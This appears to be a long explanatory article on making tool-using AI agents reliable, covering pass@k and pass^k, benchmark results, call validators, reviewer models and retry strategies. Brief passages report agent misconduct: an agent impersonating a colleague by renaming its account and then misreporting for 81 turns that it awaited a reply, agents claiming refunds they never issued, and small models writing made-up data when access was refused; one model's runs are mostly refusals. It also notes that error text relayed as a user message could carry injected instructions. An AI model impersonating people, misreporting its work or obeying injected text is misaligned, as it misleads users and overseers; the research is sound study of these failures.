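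Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each call may have been valid, but the agent never checked whether its message had reached the right person.

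These figures describe failed runs only, so they don't show how often agents catch an early error and go on to succeed. The language model Claude did all the annotation. In 59% of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, the step it chose as the first error was within one step of the one humans had marked as decisive.

Some failures had causes outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator.

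### pass@k and pass^k

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next because the model samples tokens at random and users phrase their replies differently. For *k* attempts at the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all succeed.

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can run tests on several attempts and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer service, where every customer needs a correct result the first time. (Repeating a call such as a refund can also do harm.) If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, their estimates for that task are

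pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose the support agent handles the kettle refund correctly in four of five test runs. Ten different groups of three runs are possible, and four of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%.

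Two agents with the same average can have very different scores:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every request | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always handles 80% of requests, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pass^k measures success on repeated attempts at the same task, not the chance that the next *k* customers, who all want different things, will be satisfied. Either agent has a 33% chance of handling all of five random requests correctly. But the second agent's failures are predictable, so the shop can find the requests that agent can't handle and send them to an employee.

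In τ-bench, an agent serves customers of a simulated online shop or airline while a second language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow a written policy, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, the best of 12 models, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on just under 25% of them. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 2%, so many of the tasks were reliably easy for GPT-4o and others reliably hard. It also did worse on tasks that required more changes to the database.

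Average scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Opus 4.6 leads on the retail tasks of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, with 91.9%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) cites research that found consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. Princeton researchers have paused updates to their agent leaderboards, including *TAU-bench Airline*, while they work on measuring reliability.

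### Seven points or 44

The choice of measure changes how far apart models appear. On all 467 tasks of APIFlow-Bench, the 19 models scored between 85.4% and 92.3% when one success in five runs was enough, a range of seven points. When all five runs had to succeed, they scored between 42.2% and 86.1%, a range of 44 points. Chance alone would produce a range of about seven points on the stricter measure.

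Pass@5 hides most inconsistency because it requires only one success in five attempts. A model with a 70% chance of passing a task on each attempt passes at least once 99.8% of the time, but passes all five attempts only 17% of the time. A model with a 95% chance almost always passes at least once, and passes all five 77% of the time. Tasks that no model can pass also lower every pass@5 score by about four points.

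Small models' scores dropped the most when a task counted only if the model passed it in all five runs. GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower on this measure than on average, while the frontier models scored 1.8 to 3.8 points lower. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, had the highest pass@5.

### Results for newer models

Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* now lists 24 models, and none scores higher than GPT-5.5 on the chains of 20. Kimi K3 matches it at 72.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 63.6%. Claude Fable 5 scores 16.4% because the leaderboard counts 42 of its 55 runs as refusals. It passed 9 of the other 13. MiniMax-M3 passed 7.3% of its runs, averaging 210 calls per run and giving up in more than half of them. Yet nearly 99% of this model's calls satisfied their schemas in MiniMax's own test, so well-formed calls did not prevent failure over a long chain.

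*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on more recent flagship models. Most of the researchers worked on it at Microsoft. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and the grader rejected any attempt with missing, wrong or extra changes to the database.

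| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 89.3% |

Models with similar averages can differ in how consistently they pass tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Claude Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are also close on average, but GPT-6 Astra usually either passed a task every time or failed it every time, while Kimi K3 passed almost all tasks at least once but few consistently.

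The third column gives the percentage of tasks completed in all 20 runs. Li and colleagues mainly report a more lenient estimate of pass^20, which raises each task's success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes then counts as 0.36 instead of zero, and Kimi K3 gets 17.6% instead of 13.4%. Published pass^k scores are comparable only if they use the same estimate.

Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changed between runs. An automatic audit flagged 6.3% of the customer's follow-up messages for unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked.

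Thinkingbox found a different pattern of failure from APIFlow-Bench. The database was wrong in about 99% of failed runs across 12 models. But Thinkingbox grades the final reply in only 30 of its 507 tasks, so it would miss most of the final-answer errors that APIFlow-Bench counts. Two thirds of the failed runs ended normally, after at least one call that changed data and with no error in the last tool result. A harness that checks only for error messages would count those runs as successes.

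Coding benchmarks show a similar split between how many tasks a model can solve and how consistently it solves them. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 9, but Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^3 score, 78.8%, on 17 scientific programming tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026).

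More attempts help only with failures that vary between runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one group of these tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right, and the best score was 11.1%. The paper found that failures in this group recurred across attempts.

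## Checking a call before it runs

Instead of relying on repeated attempts, the harness can check each call after the model writes it and before the tool runs. Constrained decoding enforces the schema at an earlier point, during generation, but a validator can also use information from outside the schema. There are four main kinds of check, and each uses more information than the one before:

1. A schema check uses only the call.
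2. A business rule in code compares the call with data the harness already has, such as the result of `get_order`. The shop's rule might be that a refund can't exceed the order total.
3. A state check queries the shop's database just before the call runs.
4. A second model reads the conversation and judges whether the call is what the customer needs.

Here are five wrong refunds for order A1042, in which the kettle cost 49.90 euros and the whole order 84.40:

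| Proposed refund | First check that stops it | Why the earlier checks pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 49.90 with no currency | Schema | There are none |
| 499.00, from a misplaced decimal point | Business rule | The schema accepts any positive number |
| 49.90, a minute after an employee refunded the kettle | State | The amount is below the order total, and the agent's own lookup showed no refund |
| 84.40 | Second model, if it notices that only the kettle broke | The amount equals the order total, and the database shows no earlier refund |
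| 49.90 for a kettle that arrived intact | None | The customer's claim is false, but everything on record fits it |

The shop could tighten its rule to require that every refund equal the price of one item. That would stop the refund of 84.40 but also block a correct refund for two broken mugs.

### Business rules in code

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the rules into the prompt doesn't reliably prevent violations. In its test set, which covers ten families of policies, every violating call used a tool the agent was permitted to use, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped none of them.

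*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measures what rules written in code can stop. It translates the enforceable parts of τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies into 45 rules in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. Before each call, the system tests the rules against a fresh snapshot of the database and the history of earlier calls. It blocks the call if it lacks the data to test a rule.

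Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters attempted the tasks. Across two guarded conditions, the system stopped 1,702 calls, some of them for several reasons:

- 572 lacked authority, usually because the customer hadn't confirmed the action or didn't own the record.
- 551 didn't fit the agent's tools. Nearly all of these came from telecom agents that tried to operate the customer's own device.
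- 411 came too early, for example before the agent had verified the customer's identity.
- 313 broke an outright prohibition, such as the one on cancelling a non-refundable ticket.

Some of the stopped calls conflicted with the current state, such as an attempt to cancel a flight that had already left. A schema check would have passed roughly two thirds of the stopped calls.

Without the guard, at least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed data, in 28 of about 1,390 conversations. With it, none did. The guard didn't help agents complete more tasks, though, and an agent whose call was blocked still had to work out the right one. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% when it only refused a call, and 70.9% when it also gave a reason. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

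Sankar and colleagues also prove that their program applies the rules exactly as written. The proof doesn't cover whether the rules match the company's policy. Two of the rules were deliberately stricter than the benchmark's, and together they stopped 164 calls.

Language models can write such checks, but their code is often too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to verify agents' work in general. GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected 545 of 1,566 valid cases, while Kimi K3's rejected 354 and gave no verdict on another 143. Developers can find some of these mistakes by running new rules over recorded agent behaviour before deployment, a step that *NOMOS* (2026) calls preflight.

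*Look Before You Leap* (2026) traces all false alarms to checks that compare a call with an imperfect reference, such as a list of typical refund amounts. Exact checks, such as whether order A1042 exists, produce none. When the evidence is ambiguous, the check can let the call through, perhaps with a warning.

### StateMirror and the current state

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, apply exact checks to coding agents. They call a tool call hallucinated if it takes for granted something that isn't true of the agent's environment. For a call *a* in state *s*, the set of false assumptions is

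H(*a*, *s*) = { *p* ∈ φ(*a*) : ψ(*p*, *s*) = false }

where φ(*a*) is the set of conditions the call needs and ψ tests whether a condition *p* holds in *s*. The call is hallucinated if H contains anything. For example, the command `python reproduce.py` needs a file of that name in the current folder. This definition is broader than Gorilla's, which covered only invented APIs. A refund for an order that doesn't exist would count too, even though the tool is real.

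To find out how common such calls are, the researchers examined 4,398 trajectories of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. Software flagged suspicious calls, and people confirmed that 9,595 of them were hallucinated, out of a total of 120,801 calls. Hallucinated calls occurred in 43.9% of the trajectories. They appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones.

Part of that gap arises because failed runs were longer, averaging 30 calls compared with 16 for successful ones. The per-call rates were closer, at 8.2% for failed runs and 6.2% for successful ones. The overall figure of 43.9% also depends on the sample, in which four fifths of the runs had failed.

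Missing files and wrong paths accounted for 43.3% of the hallucinated calls, and missing Python modules or names for 41.9%. Only 12.7% broke a tool's schema. When an agent recovered, it needed a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens.

StateMirror parses a call's commands and code to work out its assumptions, then tests those assumptions without changing anything. If it can't tell whether an assumption holds, it lets the call pass. Shan and colleagues compared it with language models as judges on 2,508 calls from failed runs of four coding agents, of which 1,401 were hallucinated.

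| Checker | Hallucinated calls caught | False alarms | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 1,011 | 64 | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 749 | 330 | 17.7 seconds |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 759 | 427 | 14.5 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | 624 | 185 | 16.8 seconds |

The judges were at a disadvantage because they received a summary of the code repository, while StateMirror had access to the repository itself. StateMirror caught a smaller share, 53%, of the hallucinated calls from successful runs, partly because more of those calls depended on things that exist only while a program runs. False alarms were rare in live use. StateMirror checked 3,829 calls and warned about 50, of which 46 failed when the agent ran them.

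In the last test, the researchers took 79 runs with a detected hallucination, returned to the faulty call and let the agent continue with blocking turned on. Average time fell from 739 to 623 seconds and token use fell by 11.8%, but the number of tasks solved stayed at 48 of 79.

That result makes sense, because a command that refers to a missing file usually fails anyway, and the agent can learn what went wrong from the error message. Blocking the command early saves time, but a state check can help more with calls that would otherwise succeed, such as a second refund for the same kettle.

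### Rules that depend on the conversation

Suppose the shop requires the customer to confirm every refund. The call for 49.90 euros is identical whether or not the customer has said yes, so a validator that uses only the call has to give the same verdict in both cases. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, express this limit as a formula. If *p*(*H*, *A*) is the probability that call *A* complies with the policy after history *H*, ignoring the history adds at least

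E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)]

to the validator's mean squared error. The variance measures how much *p* differs between histories that end in the same call. If half the customers have confirmed, *p* is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.25. A validator that also had the history could bring the error down to zero.

By the researchers' count, 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A business can move some of these requirements into code. For example, if the customer confirms a refund by pressing a button, the harness can record the click and check for it before running the refund call.

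For the others, PolicyGuard uses a second model as a reviewer. The reviewer receives the proposed call, the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool, and marks each requirement as met or not met. It then passes the call or blocks it with a short message. In the main test, each agent's reviewer was another copy of the same model. The table gives the share of 50 airline tasks that agents completed in all four attempts. The code checks in the middle column didn't have access to the conversation.

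| Agent | No validator | Code checks | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code checks blocked 71–79% of the calls that would have changed data, including many legitimate ones, while the second model blocked 37–58%. On tasks where the agent had to act, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 50% to 19% with the code checks.

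With 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, so some of the individual models' gains could be chance. The combined gain across the three models is statistically clearer. In both retail and telecom, GPT-5.4 completed only one more task out of 114. A separate reviewer helped more than self-checking. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own airline calls with the same policy and checklist, it scored 50%.

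### ToolCritic's eight error types

Some tool errors involve no faulty call, so a validator that waits for a call misses them. Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, therefore check every reply the agent writes, whether or not it contains a call. They distinguish eight types of error:

| Error type | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent calls `get_customer` to find the kettle's price |
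| Premature call | It calls `create_refund` before the customer has given an order number |
| Required argument | It writes 84.40 as the amount |
| Optional argument | It leaves out a reason that the customer asked it to record |
| Confirmation without a call | It tells the customer that it has issued the refund, but it hasn't called the tool |
| Hesitation | It has all the information it needs but asks about something else |
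| Made-up information | It states the kettle's price without looking it up |
| Misread result | The refund succeeds, but the agent reports that it failed |

ToolCritic is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 1,800 conversations with an inserted error and 1,800 without one. When it detects an error, it explains the problem and the agent revises its reply once. The researchers tested ToolCritic on an existing set of customer conversations, counting each one as a success if the agent made every necessary call and no unnecessary call that changed something.

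Claude 3 Sonnet's success rate rose from 14.15% to 27.88% with ToolCritic, compared with 16.62% with self-correction. ToolCritic also raised Mistral Large 2's rate from 7.35% to 10.61% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 5.46% to 10.15%, but Llama's results varied so much between two runs that the gain is weak evidence of improvement.

People also inspected revisions in 100 of Claude's conversations. They judged that 26.67% turned a wrong reply into a correct one, 26.67% improved a reply that was already correct, and 6.67% introduced an error. These percentages fit a total of 45 cases, which would mean three revisions introduced an error.

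All three agents were 2024 models. They received the correct conversation history at every turn, so the test doesn't show how a revision affects later turns. ToolCritic was also trained on the same set of tools, and Hamad and colleagues don't claim that it works on new ones. It adds one model call per turn, plus another for each revision.

### Reinforced Agent: errors fixed and answers spoiled

A reviewer can talk an agent out of a correct call. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, counted both effects at Apple. Their main agent proposes a call, a reviewer comments on it, and the agent can revise it before anything runs. The main agent was always GPT-4o, an older model that leaves a reviewer more to fix than a current flagship would. These are the results on single-turn BFCL requests:

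| Reviewer | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first prompt | 30.2% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o, revised prompt | 34.9% | 12.9% |
| o3-mini, revised prompt | 36.8% | 11.7% |

In many of the bad reviews, the reviewer marked valid calls as incomplete because they had no results, although the calls hadn't run yet. Adding an instruction that a call can stand alone without results cut needless rounds of review from 23% of cases to 8%.

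With GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, the best set-up, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.5% on requests that needed a tool and from 84.9% to 90.4% on requests where the agent should abstain. On τ²-bench, GPT-4o's average rose from 48.7% to 55.8% with another GPT-4o as the reviewer. All of that gain came from telecom, where the score rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while the airline and retail scores fell slightly.

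Review raised the average time from 1.27 to 7.87 seconds for a BFCL request and from 159 to 384 seconds for a τ²-bench conversation.

The rates in the table conflict with the paper's accuracy figures. If o3-mini fixed 36.8% of errors and made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, an agent that started at 90.9% accuracy would lose about seven percentage points, yet the paper reports a small gain. The rates are therefore more useful for ranking the reviewers than for predicting their effect.

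### When a reviewer does more harm than good

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often the agent is already right. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong calls, the agent then corrects all of those, and the reviewer spoils 3% of right calls. Out of 1,000 calls:

| | Agent with 80% accuracy | Agent with 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong calls fixed | 120 | 12 |
| Right calls | 800 | 980 |
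| Right calls spoiled | 24 | 29 |
| Accuracy with the reviewer | 89.6% | 96.3% |

The same reviewer adds almost ten points for the first agent and costs the second nearly two. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give the general formula:

change in success = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

Here *p* is the agent's failure rate without a reviewer, *r* the share of failures that the reviewer turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The reviewer helps only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*). In the example, that threshold is 0.03 / 0.63, or 4.8%, so the reviewer lowers the success rate if the agent alone succeeds more than 95.2% of the time.

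A reviewer that predicts failure well can still have a high *d*. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether an agent's run would fail, and it separated failing from successful runs very well. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% or less, and no model improved. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course for a correct answer. On household tasks that Qwen-3-8B almost always failed, the success rate rose by 2.8 points.

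They recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, each run with and without the reviewer, to estimate the three rates. Because agents vary between runs, some tasks will switch between success and failure by chance, which makes both *r* and *d* look larger than they are. Running the agent twice without the reviewer would show how much of the switching is due to chance.

The formula treats all failures as equally harmful, but for refunds they aren't. At 98% accuracy, the reviewer prevents 12 wrong calls and spoils 29 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong refund does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a spoiled one. *Look Before You Leap* makes a similar trade, accepting false alarms that an agent can recover from in order to prevent damage that it can't. The shop can reduce the harm from false alarms by sending blocked refunds to an employee. It can also skip the second model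 for lookups, as Kang and colleagues do, and use it only when the agent is about to change something.

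## Retrying after a failed call

A call that passes every check can still fail when it runs. The server may be overloaded, the agent's access token may have expired, or the tool may reject a value that the schema permits. The harness can then repeat the call automatically, or return the error to the model and let the model decide what to do next.

### Four kinds of error

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort errors by the action that should follow them:

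| Kind of error | In the refund example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | `get_order` fails because the server is overloaded | Repeat the same call, after a pause if necessary |
| Fixable | `create_refund` rejects the currency "euro" and asks for a three-letter code | Correct the value and call again |
| Unrecoverable | The agent's account has no permission to issue refunds | Stop and tell the user |
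| Ambiguous | `get_order` finds no order A1042 | Depends on the context, for example asking the customer to check the number |

The error message often shows whether a failure is temporary or lasting. On the web, status code 503 means a service is temporarily unavailable, and 403 means it refuses access. A 404 ("not found") is less clear because it can come from a brief fault or from a page that no longer exists, so Woo and colleagues leave it out of their rules for classifying errors automatically.

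### How much repetition can achieve

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 90%, at least one of three attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. This overstates the benefit of retrying if some requests can never succeed. Suppose 5% of requests always fail, for example because of missing permissions, and each attempt at the others succeeds 94.7% of the time. The first attempt then succeeds for 0.95 × 0.947 = 90% of requests, as before, but three attempts raise this to only 0.95 × (1 − 0.053³) = 95%.

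| Attempts | Every request has a 90% chance | 5% of requests always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

If 5% of requests always fail, nearly all the benefit comes from the first retry, and further retries only add cost and delay.

Attempts within one conversation can also influence each other, because the model writes each new call with the earlier failures in its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) cites an analysis by Yang of results on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where treating the attempts as independent overstated pass@3 by 17.4 percentage points.

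### Silent errors

A harness retries a call when it receives a sign of failure, such as an exception, a status code or an error flag. A silent error gives no such sign. If `get_order` returns an outdated price of 39.90 euros for the kettle, the result is well formed, so the harness does not repeat the call. A retry will happen only if the model detects that the price is wrong.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often models notice faults in tool use. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL, and in most runs the harness introduced one fault. It made a call time out, removed a tool, renamed a parameter or altered a returned value, for example by changing a number by 20–60%. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether it had treated the result as a problem.

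| Result of the call | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The agents reported problems after more than a quarter of correct results, so they probably didn't identify the fault in all of the 58.8%. Detection rates were almost the same for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters, which suggests that agents respond mainly to the presence of an error message.

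Telling the agent to briefly check every result did not help. With two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Longer reasoning didn't help either. In three model families, the reasoning version treated failures as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the version without reasoning. It changed its next action more often, but both versions reached the expected final state about equally often.

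Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, present ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that tests both explicit and silent errors. Each error is either temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent. An agent recovers by repeating a call after a temporary error. After a permanent one, it has to use an equivalent tool, or stop if there is none. These are the average recovery rates of nine models, with a prompt that warned them about tool failures:

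| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent error | 27.7% | 17.6% |

A simple retry would have fixed the silent temporary errors, but the models usually continued with the wrong result. Recovery averaged about 37 points lower for silent errors than for explicit ones.

Larger models were only slightly better at recovering from faults. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size came with a success rate 17.9 points higher on tasks without faults, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, and they date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

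Code can make some silent errors explicit by checking results as well as calls. In the refund example, the prices of the kettle and the mugs should add up to the order total of 84.40 euros. If the kettle's price comes back as 39.90, the sum is ten euros short, and the harness can repeat `get_order` or report the mismatch to the model.

### Where the model finds the error

A model doesn't always choose the right next action, even after an explicit error. Woo and colleagues found that the same message can produce different behaviour depending on where it appears in the conversation. Their experiments, published in November 2026, covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

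Normally, the harness puts the error in a tool message directly after the failed call. The researchers compared this with four alternatives:

| Arrangement | Failed call and error | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | None |
| Guidance in the tool message | Kept | One sentence of guidance after the error |
| Replacement | Removed | A note in the user's earlier message |
| New turn | Kept | The same note in a new user message |
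| Replacement in a new turn | Removed | The same note in a new user message |

The note contains the failed call, its arguments, the error and a sentence of guidance on the right action. After a temporary error, for example, the guidance is that repeating the call should work. The experiments therefore measure whether models follow advice, not whether they can diagnose an error themselves.

In the first study, six models received simulated errors from read-only tools. With the original arrangement, Llama 3.1 8B repeated the call after 98% of temporary errors. The other five each did so after at most 37%, and one of them never did. When a note replaced the failed call, those five almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors, even without the guidance sentence.

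But with replacement, the Llama models often failed to stop when they should have. After an unrecoverable error, Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases with the original arrangement, 2% with replacement and 100% with the new turn. Stronger wording didn't solve the problem. With replacement, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool again in all 60 cases despite the sentence "Do not call any tool again", but it stopped in 59 of 60 when the note came in a new user message after the failed call.

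For models other than Llama, replacement and the new turn worked about equally well on the simulated errors. The researchers also inserted errors into real coding sessions and tested one model from each of two size groups. In those sessions, the new turn led to the right action 34.4 points more often than the original arrangement.

The researchers then built the new-turn arrangement into an inference engine that uses rules to recognise errors and classify them by their wording. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, this raised the success rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults, where Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3% to 43%.

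The rules produced the right advice for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9%, and no advice for the rest. A client with access to every error's type scored another 16.8 and 18.5 points higher in the two groups, even though it put its advice in the tool message, a placement that had usually worked less well. A harness often has this information because it ran the tool, so it can report to the model whether an error is temporary.

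On Kraishan's tasks, which Woo and colleagues call Loud/Quiet, the method brought no measurable gain, with scores changing by −1.1 and +0.5 points. One reason may be that most of the explicit faults did little damage. Kraishan compared the final state of each run with that of a fault-free run. The states matched for 59.6% of runs with a timeout and 59.2% of runs with a renamed parameter, close to the 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. Removing a tool lowered the figure to 39.9%, but the engine's rules classify a missing tool as ambiguous and give no advice about it.

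In a small test, the method also made a coding agent more likely to report a failure instead of making up data. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the note, Qwen3-8B wrote a results file with made-up data in 33% of runs, and Qwen3-32B did so in 50%. With the note, the agent reported the access problem in all 12 runs and never wrote the file.

The note copies the tool's error text into a user message, which models give more authority than tool output, so an attacker could hide instructions in an error. Woo and colleagues didn't test this risk. The strongest current models may also need less help, since the models in APIFlow-Bench passed 89.3% of runs that required waiting and retrying.

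### Naming the permitted alternatives

For a fixable error, the content of the message matters too. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback on rejected commands in 50 text games. In each game, the model had to reach a goal, such as taking an object from a chest in another room. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, which the game ran. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, up to a total of four attempts.

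The table shows the share of games won. The examples translate each kind of feedback to a refund call with an invalid currency.

| Feedback | In the refund example | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error | "Invalid argument" | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected value | "`currency` was 'euro'" | 36% | 18% |
| The same plus alternatives, in prose | "`currency` was 'euro'; use EUR, USD or GBP" | 70% | 58% |
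| The same plus alternatives, in JSON | The same information in named fields | 72% | 58% |

The complete JSON feedback raised success by 44 and 42 points compared with the original error. Naming the alternatives accounted for 36 and 40 of those points. Writing the feedback in prose instead of JSON made almost no difference.

More attempts didn't make up for poor feedback. In a subset of 15 games, models that received only the original error won no more games with eight attempts than with four. With the complete feedback, Llama won two more and Qwen won one more.

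The gain may be smaller for ordinary tool calls. A text game can list up to 12 currently possible commands, and one of them is often the next step towards the goal. The shop's validator can list the three currencies, but it can't supply the right refund amount. Feedback also requires a validator that detects the error. In a side test with 15 programming tasks, all of Qwen's first answers passed the one visible test, so the model received no feedback, even though one answer later failed the hidden tests.

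### Small models that repeat the failed call

Very small models have the opposite problem from those that seldom retry. They tend to repeat a call that can't work. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on calls with fixable errors, such as a missing argument. The measure compares the probability of the failed call before and after the model receives the error:

G = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*)

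Here *C* is the conversation before the attempt, *a* is the failed call and *o* is the error message. If the error message helps, the model becomes less likely to repeat the failed call, and *G* is positive.

G was negative for all six models. With four candidate calls to choose from, the average probability the models gave the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that the harness had recorded the call. About 83% of the effect remained, so the models were mainly copying the call because its text was in the conversation. Rewording the error message made hardly any difference.

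Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks with different harnesses:

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the error | 16% | 33% |
| Deletes the call and the error | 80% | 33% |
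| Keeps both but blocks the failed call during decoding | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure caused the most repetition because it restored the exact prompt that had produced the wrong call, and with greedy decoding the model wrote the same call again. Woo and colleagues avoid this by replacing the failure with a note, which changes the prompt.

Blocking the failed call clearly reduced repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks, because the model often wrote another wrong call or plain prose instead. Telling the model not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks, for reasons Gumaan couldn't identify, but its effect on repetition was within the margin of error.

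Exact repetition seems to be much rarer in larger models. In Kraishan's test, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after a fault in up to 22.2% of runs, but they used identical arguments each time in at most 1.8%. Repeating a call is the right response to a temporary error, so a harness should block repeated calls only after errors that a repeat can't fix.

### Searching for a different sequence of calls

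Sometimes every call runs without an error but the task is still not done, and the agent needs a different sequence of calls. Xia, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *One Readout, Many Repairs*, present ReCommit, which searches for one after a failed run. Each new attempt starts from the original state. The method separates the choice of operations, such as "update an issue" or "post a message", from the details of each call:

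1. A diffusion language model reads the request and the failed attempt, and scores every available operation in a single pass.
2. ReCommit uses these scores to rank sets of operations that the repair may use.
3. For the best set, it first builds a sequence of calls from fixed rules and the information available, with a language model filling in any missing arguments.
4. If another attempt is available, a language model writes a sequence freely from the same set of operations. ReCommit then moves on to the next set.
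5. If the service rejects some calls in a sequence, ReCommit removes them and runs the rest once more from the original state.

Xia and colleagues tested ReCommit on 631 failed runs by Qwen3-8B in four workplace applications, including Slack and a calendar. With three attempts, it repaired 22.0% of them, compared with 12.5% for the best alternative that used a model of the same size. It was also faster, taking 34 seconds per failed run compared with 87. A method based on the larger Qwen3-32B repaired 25.8% but took 350 seconds.

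Increasing ReCommit's attempts from three to thirteen raised its rate only from 22.0% to 24.6%. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have risen to about 66%. ReCommit tries its best candidates first, which explains part of the difference, but many of the failures were probably ones it could not fix.

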